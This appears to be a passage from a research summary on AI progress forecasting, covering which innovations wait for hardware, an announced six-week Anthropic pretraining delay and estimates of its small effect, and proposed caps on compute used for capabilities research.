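Studies of individual ideas show that some have to wait for hardware and others don't. Half the innovations in the catalog needed so little hardware that more or better researchers could probably have found them sooner. But most refinements that work in models of every size bring only small gains, and the transformer gave much larger gains to developers with more computing power. Faster research will probably help first with software that runs existing models more efficiently and with refinements that small tests can confirm. New model designs are more likely to have to wait for hardware, especially if their advantage appears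 only in large models.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the six-week pretraining delay on November 30, 2026, in a follow-up to a September essay calling for slower AI development, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay moved the start of the run from November to January. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the main reasons as protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment, and does not mention a shortage of chips.

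Lifland's median estimate of the effect on dangerous capabilities, two to three days, is only 5–7% of the six-week delay. The effect is so short because Anthropic's staff and AI models can keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the postponed model can use whatever they find.

This reasoning doesn't depend on hardware being scarce. A company with plenty of chips could also postpone a training run and lose little time, as long as its research continued. Growth in computing power would also help, although Lifland doesn't rely on it. If Anthropic's computing power doubles every six months, a run that starts six weeks late could use about 17% more. A three-month run would then take about 2.6 months, recovering about 13 of the 42 days of delay.

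Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic could lose a noticeable part of its lead with one model even if dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In Gould and Bostock's simulations, waiting 14 days for every model delays superintelligence by 37 days. This is far longer than Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay, but still short, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

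Computing power matters most when a rule restricts its use for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power. In their example, a company uses 64% for such research, so the limit would cut it by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that starting the limit in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) also expect such a limit to slow progress immediately.
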